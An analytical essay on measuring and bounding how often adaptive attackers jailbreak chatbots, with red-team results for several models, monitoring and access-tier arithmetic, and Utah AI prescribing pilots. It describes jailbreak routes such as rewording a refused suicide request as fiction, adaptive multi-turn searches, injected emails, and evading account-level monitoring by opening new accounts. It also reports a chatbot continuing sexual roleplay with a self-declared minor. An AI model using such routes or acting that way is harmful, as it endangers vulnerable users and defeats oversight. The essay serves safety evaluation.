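Tests on random prompts can't put an upper limit on how often a determined user will succeed, because that user doesn't choose prompts at random. An adaptive adversary is a person or program that changes each attempt in response to the system's last answer. Suppose one prompt in a million always makes a chatbot describe a suicide method and every other prompt is safe. The average failure rate is then one in a million, and 30,000 random tests have a 97% chance of finding no failures. But anyone who discovers that prompt can get the method every time and can post the prompt online.

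Angell and colleagues found that real models can also be far weaker against one wording of a request than another. An average over fixed prompts can therefore understate the risk from an adversary, who will use whichever wording works. Extreme-value forecasts don't solve this problem, because they depend on deployment prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts.

### How attempts add up

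An attempt budget is the number of tries that testers assume an adversary will make. If each try has a fixed 0.1% chance of success, the cumulative formula gives a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and 63% in 1,000. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that this formula need not hold when requests differ in difficulty or when the attacker adapts. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.)

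The table shows how much those two complications can matter. All its figures are invented, and in every column the average chance of success on the first try is 0.1%.

| Tries per request | Every request has the same fixed chance | One request in 100 has a 10% chance, the rest none | The chance grows by a twentieth after each failed try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
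| 50 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 19% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 93% |

When requests differ in difficulty, the average success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones take many more tries. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this with data from repeated attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, using 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, as the cumulative formula predicts. The average success rate over all requests usually approached 100% much more slowly, following a power law, because a few requests had a tiny chance of success on any one try. Llama 3 was the exception because attackers succeeded on every request within their budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average.

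A tester can use this pattern to predict the result of a larger budget. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances of success for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If Sₙ is the share of requests broken within n tries, the predicted share for a larger budget N is

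1 − (1 − Sₙ) × (n/N)^α,

where α describes how common the stubborn requests are and comes from the same small test. In an invented example, 40% of requests break within 100 tries and α is 0.3. The formula predicts that 70% will break within 1,000 tries. Someone who assumed that all requests were equally difficult would predict 99.4%. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, predictions for 1,000 tries from 100 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

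They also found that the most effective attack can depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer that ranks threats by their success on a single try could prepare for the wrong one.

Feng and colleagues' formula assumes that the tries on each request are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from earlier tries. It also assumes that the attacker must succeed on a given list of requests. Someone who only wants a working description of a suicide method can drop a request that keeps failing and try an easier one, so slow average progress across the list offers little protection.

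### When the repeated answers fool the grader

An attacker can get further just by repeating the same request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old and small model, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three graders counted any attack as successful. With 100 answers per request, a grader model that checked for specific and convincing content found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. A cruder grader, which checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, found at least one for all 50.

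More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 63% of the time. A test that counts a request as broken after a single flag can therefore report a vulnerability that doesn't exist. In one family of attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the success rate was 96% under a crude grader and 2.7% under a stricter one. Many of the supposed successes only restated the request. People should therefore read the answers counted as successes in any test that allows many attempts.

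### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, provides the strongest evidence against relying on fixed attacks. The researchers tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also ran an online competition with over 500 participants, who beat the defences in every scenario, while the fixed attacks did not beat them in any.

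Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten rather than how much effort that would take, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power. They also tested each defence on its own, whereas a commercial chatbot combines several. Some of the defences were meant to stop malicious text in a web page or email from hijacking an AI agent, which is a different problem from a user seeking a harmful answer.

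Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used an attacking program to try to make three newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, give harmful answers to 7,826 requests. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of five grader models, each from a different company, judged it harmful.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
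|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The first row overstates the gap between the templates and the adaptive search. Franco tried six templates on each request and counted each try separately, but counted each adaptive search once, however many prompts it used. The templates succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, the rates if every success was on a different request. Even at those rates, the adaptive search was about eight times as successful against Opus 4.8 and 23 times as successful against Fable 5, though it also had more tries.

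The adaptive search seems to have benefited less from learning than the invented table above might suggest. More than half of its successes against both Fable models came in the first of three rounds, when it had had little chance to learn from the models' answers. New successes were much rarer by the third round.

The newest model, Fable 5.1, failed most often on the two kinds of attack that all three models faced. It failed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 2.7% for Fable 5. Fable 5 did better partly because it more often gave no answer at all. When Franco counted only the cases in which the model replied, the adaptive search succeeded about 10% of the time against both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 12% against Fable 5.1. The comparison between the two Fable models is also imperfect because the later tests included a different attacking model. None of the tests included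 the monitoring and filters of a finished product.

Longer conversations can also reveal differences between models that perform similarly on single messages. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the technology company Cisco, found that single-message attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% against GPT-5.4. Over several turns, the rates rose to 11.2% and 24.7%, respectively.

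### GPT-6 Astra against attackers that adapt

OpenAI used both kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. For the fixed test, attacker models wrote prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of them, depending on the subject, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused between 5.8% and 59%. OpenAI expected the older model to do badly, since the prompts targeted models like it. The result is more convincing because half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training. However, none of the attackers could adjust its prompts in response to Astra's answers.

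In the second test, attackers could probe the model over several turns, read its answers and change their strategy. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the n attempts allowed, which is a much stricter standard than a low average failure rate. If attempts were independent, a model would need to fail in at most about one in 1,950 to have a 95% chance of getting through 100 without a failure. OpenAI again used attackers that were not used in training and that differed considerably from those that were.

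OpenAI presents the result as a graph. In the text, it gives no survival rate for any budget and says only that Astra did better than earlier models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, describes the worst-case result as "far from 100%" and concludes that a determined user will be able to jailbreak the model. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers and other protections around Astra, so the graph doesn't show how often such a user would succeed against ChatGPT.

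Two related tests have published numbers, though they concern attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The security company Gray Swan estimated that an attacker given 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested "dots", its always-on agents powered by Astra, with a program that kept rewriting a malicious email in response to the agent's behaviour. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded.

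Those attempts formed 100 chains in which each email built on the one before, so the chain is the safer unit to count. None of the 100 chains succeeded, which gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 3% per chain. Dividing three by 2,638 instead gives 0.1%, which is at best the risk from a single email. Both figures apply only to that attacking program.

### Hostile, curious and distressed users

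Most of these tests imitate a hostile expert who wants a harmful answer, knows how earlier attacks worked and can automate thousands of attempts. Children and people in crisis also try to get past safeguards, but for different reasons and probably with far fewer attempts.

Ersoz and colleagues contrast the "adversarial adult" with the "curious child". They describe children as repeating themselves, taking words literally, appealing to the chatbot's sympathy, or bringing up a forbidden topic through a story or homework. Their study doesn't test this description, though it is plausible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the first version of each prompt in a child's voice, and a program then revised it up to 15 times to get past refusals, as a persistent attacker would. Adult testers typed the results into a child's account. No children took part, and the researchers didn't check the wording with specialists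 in child development.

A child can also use an expert's attack by copying a prompt from a video or a friend. Tests with known attacks are useful here because they try roughly what the child would do. Franco's low rates for fixed templates are reassuring about copied prompts of that kind, but they don't cover templates published later.

Someone in distress may recast a request as fiction after a refusal, perhaps by saying that a character in a story wants to die. They may not be trying to defeat the safeguards. The chatbot receives nearly the same words from a novelist, an attacker and a person at risk, and a single rewording can be enough to get past the safeguards. Franco's persuasive rewordings succeeded between 0.4% and 7.6% of the time, depending on the model. But a program chose those rewordings, and the requests ranged from fraud to malware, so the figures don't estimate how often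 a suicidal person's rewording would work.

Some evidence about persistence is more relevant to vulnerable users. In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots failed more often on some topics when a simulated teenager pushed back on a limit. OpenAI has also seen real users keep trying to steer a model or pursue a harmful aim across several conversations, but it doesn't say how often this happens or how many of those users were children or in crisis.

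OpenAI also tests Astra with simulated users who press it on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance over long conversations. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. A chatbot that gave 19 good replies and then described a suicide method would score 95% for that conversation, but it would fail under the rule OpenAI uses for hostile attackers. That stricter rule seems more suitable for suicidal users, because one bad answer may harm them however many good ones came before it.

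The number of tries a test allows should also be realistic for each kind of user. Suppose a chatbot has a 0.1% chance of failing each time a child rewords a forbidden question, and the child gives up after five tries. The child would succeed about 0.5% of the time, far less often than an expert with 100 tries. But many users can still get harmful answers even if each makes only a few tries. If a million children did this once, about 5,000 of them would get the harmful answer.

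### What a developer can claim

A developer can put an upper bound on how often a given kind of attacker, with a given budget, would succeed against a given version of the system. The natural unit is the campaign, meaning all of one attacker's attempts at one goal. Suppose a developer runs 299 independent campaigns of up to 100 attempts each, and none succeeds. By the zero-failure formula, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such campaigns would succeed. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take 29,956 campaigns without a success, or up to three million attempts.

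A full claim might read: "In campaigns of up to 100 attempts by this attacking program to obtain a suicide method, this version of the chatbot, with all its safeguards running, fails in fewer than 1% of campaigns." The developer would also have to say how it chose the goals and who graded the answers. It should name the model behind the attacking program too, because a more capable model may find weaknesses that the first one missed.

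The number of attempts doesn't fully describe an attacker's budget, because one attempt may be a single message and another may follow hours of computation. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the small model Vicuna, and one led the other by 32 percentage points. When they changed the number and arrangement of attempts so that both attacks produced at most five answers per request, the same attack trailed by 50 points. A claim that a chatbot "resists 100 attempts" is hard to interpret without such details.

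A new version of a model can be less robust in one area and more robust in another. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of persuasive rewordings rose from 0.4% to 7.6%, while that of adaptive searches for content that endangers children fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A developer that reused its Fable 5 claims for Fable 5.1 would have overstated the risk from adaptive searches and, more dangerously, understated the risk from persuasive rewordings.

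Human attackers make the class harder to define. If 300 volunteers fail to break a chatbot, the result supports a bound for similar people with similar time and rewards. The bound doesn't cover an expert who didn't take part or one who kept a successful method secret.

### The method nobody has tried yet

Critics can fairly object that a claim of this kind doesn't cover new attacks, because no amount of testing with known methods can bound how often an unknown method would succeed. The developers of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke could have described their original tests accurately, including the attackers and the budget, and still left their users exposed to later attacks.

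Developers reply that a new attack method still has to get past a system that limits attempts, monitors for misuse and changes after an attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes such layers, including refusals by the model, classifiers, later detection of misuse and more caution with higher-risk accounts. The company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potential risks, and it retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Mowshowitz also considers monitoring from outside the model to be its real defence.

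Some simple arithmetic shows when monitoring helps. Let s be the chance that one attempt succeeds and d the chance that monitoring detects it and closes the account. If the two are independent and the attacker never gives up, the chance of a success by the time the account closes is

s / (s + d − s × d).

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (s) and a 2% chance of being detected (d), both invented values, the attacker succeeds 4.8% of the time. Without monitoring, the attacker would be certain to succeed eventually. If a new method works on 5% of attempts, the attacker succeeds about 72% of the time even with monitoring. Monitoring is therefore much better at stopping attackers who need many tries than those who arrive with a good method. It is also weaker when attackers can open new accounts. With 20 accounts, the first attacker's chance of success rises from 4.8% to 62%.

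Fixing a jailbreak quickly limits how many people can use it. If 1,000 people a day copied a new jailbreak, 2,000 would have used it before a fix that took two days, and about 30,000 before a fix that took a month (these figures are also invented). A developer could test its repair process by measuring how long it takes to notice and block a new attack, and by checking that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

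These measures protect people from a hostile expert better than they protect a person in crisis. An expert who obtains instructions for a crime may need weeks to use them, which leaves time to investigate. A suicidal person may act on an answer within minutes, so fixing the chatbot the next day may help only other users. Closing the account or refusing more widely could also cut that person off from the chatbot's help. In crisis conversations, the developer has to make sure the answer stays safe even after the user rewords the question several times. A user who keeps rewording a question about suicide should be treated as a possible emergency before being treated as an attacker.

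## How should the evidence decide who gets access, and to what?

An access tier is a group of users who get the same features and safeguards and share one limit on the failure rate. A developer can make it a rule to open a feature to a tier only when the upper 95% confidence bound on that tier's failure rate is below its limit. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a feature with too few tests stays closed, just as a dangerous one does.

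### One product, three tiers

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to remember users' personal problems and bring them up in later conversations. It tests this feature in 5,000 risky conversations for each of three tiers. All the numbers are invented.

| Tier | Failures in 5,000 tests | Upper bound per 1,000 | Limit per 1,000 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 20 | 5.8 | 10 | Release |
| Teenagers | 2 | 1.3 | 1 | Hold back |
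| People showing signs of crisis | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Hold back |

The feature is available to adults, for whom it failed most often in testing, but not to people in crisis, for whom it never failed. The teenagers' result would easily have been good enough for adults. The observed rate for teenagers, 0.4 failures per 1,000 tests, is even below the limit set for them, but 5,000 tests are too few to rule out a true rate above that limit.

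A user belongs to the strictest tier that applies, so a teenager in crisis is in the crisis tier. Nobody signs up for that tier, so withholding the feature means switching it off partway through a conversation. The chatbot will miss some crises, so the tests for adults and teenagers must include people whose crisis goes unrecognised.

Utah has also moved from pooled to separate evidence. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules so that companies can try out AI products under supervision. One of them, Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Originally, its AI could qualify for lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 of its own. Under the old rule, a group with five prescriptions could have qualified because of prescriptions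 in other groups.

### When the bound is too high

More testing makes sense for the teenagers, because their observed rate is well below the limit. If the true rate is 0.4 per 1,000, a new test of 17,000 conversations that allows up to ten failures would give the feature just over a 90% chance of passing. The company can't keep extending the old test until the feature passes, because each extra look at the results raises the chance that a feature that exceeds the limit will pass by luck.

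Before testing began, the company could have chosen a rule that allows repeated checks. One such rule uses a score that starts at 1. Each safe conversation multiplies the score by (1 − q)/(1 − L) and each failure multiplies it by q/L, where L is the limit and q is a lower rate that the company hopes to achieve. The company passes if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the company checks. With q at a tenth of the teenagers' limit, the company would need about 3,330 conversations without a failure to pass, compared with 2,995 in a test of fixed length. Each failure would add about 2,560 to the number of safe conversations needed. After two failures in 5,000 conversations, the company would need roughly 3,440 more safe ones.

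The limit for people in crisis is much stricter, and showing that the feature meets it would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. The company may prefer to remove the feature for them, especially if remembering old problems helps little in an emergency. The chatbot's ordinary answers would still need their own bound. The company could instead add a safeguard, but that would change the product, so it would have to test again.

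Handing the conversation to a person removes the risk that the AI's next answer will be harmful. In a Utah pilot, an AI run by Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions such as antidepressants. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to pass the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidality or signs of mania. This safeguard fails if the AI misses the signs or no clinician is available.

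For a large chatbot, having enough people available is the harder problem. Roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT handed each of them over to a person, and each handover took half an hour (an invented figure), OpenAI would need about 15,000 full-time staff, even with no false alarms. It could instead hand over only the most urgent conversations or rely on existing crisis lines, but those would need enough staff too.

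If none of these brings the bound below the limit, the company has to exclude the group from the feature.

### Why two safeguards can fail together

The chance that two safeguards both miss a crisis is the first one's miss rate multiplied by the second one's miss rate on the crises the first missed. Multiplying their overall miss rates gives the right answer only if their errors are independent.

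Filters' errors usually aren't independent, because some messages are hard for every filter. Suppose 2% of crisis messages are indirect hints, and each of two filters misses 40% of the hints and 0.2% of everything else. Each filter's overall miss rate is about 1%. Even if their errors are unrelated within each kind of message, both filters miss 16% of the hints. Together they miss about one crisis message in 310, not the one in 10,000 that multiplying their overall miss rates would suggest.

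A developer can avoid this mistake by testing the second safeguard on cases that the first one missed. The audit of Ash checked how the chatbot responded in the 80 at-risk conversations that its classifier had missed, and found three failures. Multiplying the classifier's miss rate by this failure rate is valid, but with only 80 conversations, the true failure rate could be about 9%.

A second safeguard helps most when it uses different information from the first. Two classifiers that read the same message will probably miss the same hints, but a system that also uses earlier conversations might catch some of them.

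### Opening access in stages

Utah's acne pilot, which began in October 2026, shows how a regulator can widen access as evidence builds. Nolla Health's AI prescribes creams and gels to adults without an office visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the pilot has three stages of physician review.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, each day. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

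The state gives a different account. It says two doctors must independently approve every prescription in the first stage, but later checks are less frequent, with weekly reviews followed by monthly samples of at least 10%. To advance, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a reason not to prescribe, such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18. The version that binds Nolla is the safety protocol attached to the company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

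If doctors found no errors in the first 100 cases, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%, and 500 cases without an error would lower it to about 0.6%. The 95% benchmark is less strict, because it allows five disagreements in 100 cases. But a disagreement is not always an error, because two doctors can reasonably choose different creams.

The evidence on hard stops could be much weaker. Suppose five of the first 100 patients have a reason not to get a prescription, and the AI catches all five. The upper bound on its miss rate is then 45%. If it caught all 25 such patients among 500, the upper bound would still be 11%. The pilot will produce the least evidence about the people the hard stops are meant to protect.

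This may be acceptable for mild acne, because a patient can usually stop using the wrong cream without lasting damage. The Office says it is less willing to test an AI when a wrong answer would do greater harm and be harder to undo. By that reasoning, 100 clean cases would be far too few for a chatbot that talks to suicidal people.

Legion's psychiatric pilot has tougher benchmarks. A doctor checks the first 250 prescription renewals before they go to a pharmacy, and the AI must agree with the doctor more than 98% of the time. Doctors review the next 1,000 after they are sent, and the required agreement rises to more than 99%. An AI whose true agreement rate was 98% would have a 44% chance of passing the first stage but less than a 1% chance of passing the second. Chatbot developers could likewise raise the required standard as they reduce supervision.

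### Monitoring after release

After release, the company has to watch for a failure rate above the limit, and it will want to check the data constantly. Ordinary significance tests don't account for repeated checks. If the company tested each day's conversations separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

The running score solves this problem too if the company sets q above the limit. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 and q is four in 10,000. Each failure multiplies the score by four, and every 1,000 safe conversations reduce it by about a quarter. The company withdraws the feature if the score reaches 20. Three failures in the first 3,900 conversations or four in the first 8,500 would be enough. If the true rate is within the limit, the chance that the company ever withdraws the feature by mistake is at most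 5%.

If the true rate were four in 10,000, the score would take about 14,000 conversations on average to reach 20. By then, five or six people would have encountered a failure. Monitoring therefore limits the damage from a bad release, but it can't replace testing before release. A long safe period also lowers the score so much that a later deterioration takes much longer to detect, so the company should restart the score after every update.

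The score requires detecting nearly every failure. If reviewers read a random 10% of conversations, they miss about nine in ten failures. They can still estimate the failure rate, but they need about ten times as many conversations to collect the same evidence.

Incident reports can reveal serious cases sooner. The companies in Utah's acne and physical therapy pilots must report severe patient harm within 24 hours. After a single report, without anyone having to calculate a rate, the AI must stop acting alone and doctors go back to reviewing every case. Nolla's agreement also bars it from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's output, so an injured patient can still seek compensation if the AI met every benchmark.

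A lack of reports is weaker evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated in an update after about three months that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But a medical practitioner had to authorise every renewal during that time, so the practitioners were partly responsible for the good record. A chatbot user who should have received a crisis referral may not know that anything was missing, and so can't report it.

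A chatbot developer can roll back a bad release by restoring the previous version or by closing the feature to one tier. Restoring the previous version is safe only if it met the limit for the affected group. The developer also needs to plan for people using the feature at that moment, because someone in crisis might feel abandoned if it suddenly shuts down.

### Learning from people who could be hurt

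Simulated users can differ from real ones in ways that simulation can't reveal, so at some point a developer needs evidence from real vulnerable people. Doctors in Utah disagreed with the state about when collecting it is acceptable. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. State officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every prescription renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

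That is a good defence of the pilot's first phase. The state could learn how often the AI was wrong while doctors reviewed its decisions before they reached patients. A chatbot developer could do something similar by having the model draft replies for crisis-line counsellors, who would correct them before sending. The share of drafts needing serious correction would estimate the failure rate with real people in crisis. But counsellors might approve a plausible but bad draft, and people who contact a crisis line may write differently from those who confide only in a chatbot.

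Utah is also testing a chatbot directly with young people. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* page describes a phased rollout of an emotional support app in school districts. Parents must consent, and the app immediately refers high-risk situations to trusted adults. The pilot is partly meant to find out how reliably it does this, so the app may sometimes fail to refer a student who is at risk.

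Consent is difficult here. A teenager whose parent is abusive may be unable to ask for parental permission, so the study may miss some of the students who most need help. An adult in acute crisis cannot easily weigh the risks of an experiment, but they could consent earlier, while they are well.

Developers also lose safety evidence when they exclude vulnerable people from studies. Nolla's pilot blocks minors, which protects them from its mistakes, but acne is most common in teenagers, and the pilot won't show how safely the AI could treat them. Studying real users seems defensible once a developer has learned what it can from simulations, provided the participants stand to benefit and a person can step in before a failure does harm. Quietly trying an untested version on some users in crisis would meet neither condition.

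### What conformal risk control and safety cases guarantee

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a setting, such as how suspicious a crisis filter should be. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, note that it offers guarantees from a finite sample without assuming any particular distribution. To use it on a filter, a developer collects n real or realistic crisis messages and makes the filter more cautious until

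(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit.

With 999 messages and a limit of 1%, the filter may miss at most nine of them. With a limit of one in 10,000, the developer needs at least 9,999 messages and no misses.

That is only a third of the 30,000 clean tests that the release rule requires, because the guarantee is weaker. It covers only the average miss rate over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so the rate in any single repetition can exceed the limit. In the example with 9,999 messages, there is about a 37% chance that the chosen setting's miss rate would be higher than one crisis in 10,000. A developer could use the method to choose the setting and then test it on new messages before release.

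The guarantee also assumes that future messages come from the same source as the collected ones, and that making the filter more cautious never increases the loss being controlled. The second assumption holds for missed crises but may not hold for harm in general, because a more cautious chatbot can refuse people who need an answer.

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Schwarzer and Niekum describe it as the structure into which developers assemble evidence such as test results. For the teenagers in the three-tier example, the company would have to argue that:

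- the limit is strict enough
- the product recognises nearly all teenagers
- the test conversations resemble real ones
- the grader catches nearly all failures
- the upper bound is below the limit

A company can use this format to write a persuasive case for a dangerous product, but the format helps critics identify which step they doubt. It also shows how doubts add up. If each of the five claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%, even though the company reports "95% confidence" for its test.

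Someone outside the company should therefore judge the case. In Utah, a company may propose its own benchmarks, but the Office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them, with advice from clinicians. A chatbot company that sets its own limit, writes its own argument and approves it has no such check.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors

In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, Character.AI decided to bar under-18s from its main feature, open-ended chats with invented characters. Fortune (2025) reported that the ban would take effect by November 25, after an initial limit of two hours a day. The company also announced a new system for checking ages and planned to let teenagers keep making videos and stories with the characters.

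In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, Character.AI cited "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers do and should use the technology, but it did not cite a failure rate. Under the release rule, a company doesn't need to prove that a feature is dangerous before closing it, so the lack of a rate is no objection to the ban. But without one, nobody can say what result would justify reopening the chats.

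Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, describes how easily they can sign up with a false age. Its evidence that minors still get access is anecdotal and comes partly from what they post on TikTok.

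In accounts collected by *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), one minor described losing an app that had helped with their mental health. Others wanted companies to block only sexual content. But another user reported that a chatbot continued a sexual roleplay after they had said they were underage. Targeted limits like blocking sexual content are an alternative to excluding minors only if the safeguards enforcing them work.

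### Do excluded teenagers end up somewhere worse?

Opponents of exclusion argue that teenagers who lose access to one chatbot will move to a less safe one. No study has measured how often this happens. *Protective-Design Pre-Emption in Child-Facing Generative AI* (2026) warns that general-purpose chatbots may displace chatbots made for children, which already reach few children, but leaves the size of the effect an open question.

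The closest evidence comes from age checks on pornography sites. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* studies US states that required these checks, where several prominent adult websites responded by blocking everyone. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top sites, about 50 were on sites that never blocked anyone. Of the other 50, about 30 continued through VPNs, which hide a user's location, about 10 moved to sites without restrictions, and about 10 disappeared. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* found a similar pattern in searches. Three months after a law passed, searches for a major site that complied had fallen by about 51%, while searches for one that didn't had risen by 48.1%.

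These studies cover users of all ages, but they suggest that evasion could matter more than switching products. A teenager attached to a particular character may not want a substitute. Suppose that 60% of excluded teenagers give a false age and get the adult version, 20% move to another product and 20% stop. The table applies that split to two invented products.

| Failures per 1,000 risky conversations | Careful chatbot | Risky companion app |
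|---|---|---|
| Teen version before exclusion | 1 | 20 |
| Adult version | 3 | 20 |
| Other product that teenagers move to | 10 | 10 |
| Average after exclusion, counting those who stop as zero | 3.8 | 14 |

Exclusion nearly quadruples the failure rate for people who used the careful chatbot but cuts it by 30% for people who used the risky app. The argument that excluded users will turn to less safe products is therefore much stronger when it comes from a company whose product is among the safest, and such a company should be able to publish failure rates that show this. If companies could make the argument without evidence, any of them could use it to justify excluding no one.

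The calculation leaves out any good the conversations did. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) argues that anyone recommending such restrictions must weigh the harms of access against the harms of restriction. Teenagers who stop using a chatbot count as zero failures in the table, but some may have lost their only source of support.

Even a strong case against excluding teenagers doesn't justify giving them a feature whose bound is above their limit. The company can hold back that feature and still offer teenagers a narrower product that helps with schoolwork and gives them a clear way to reach a person when they are in trouble. That product would need its own tests, because some teenagers will bring up suicide while doing their homework.
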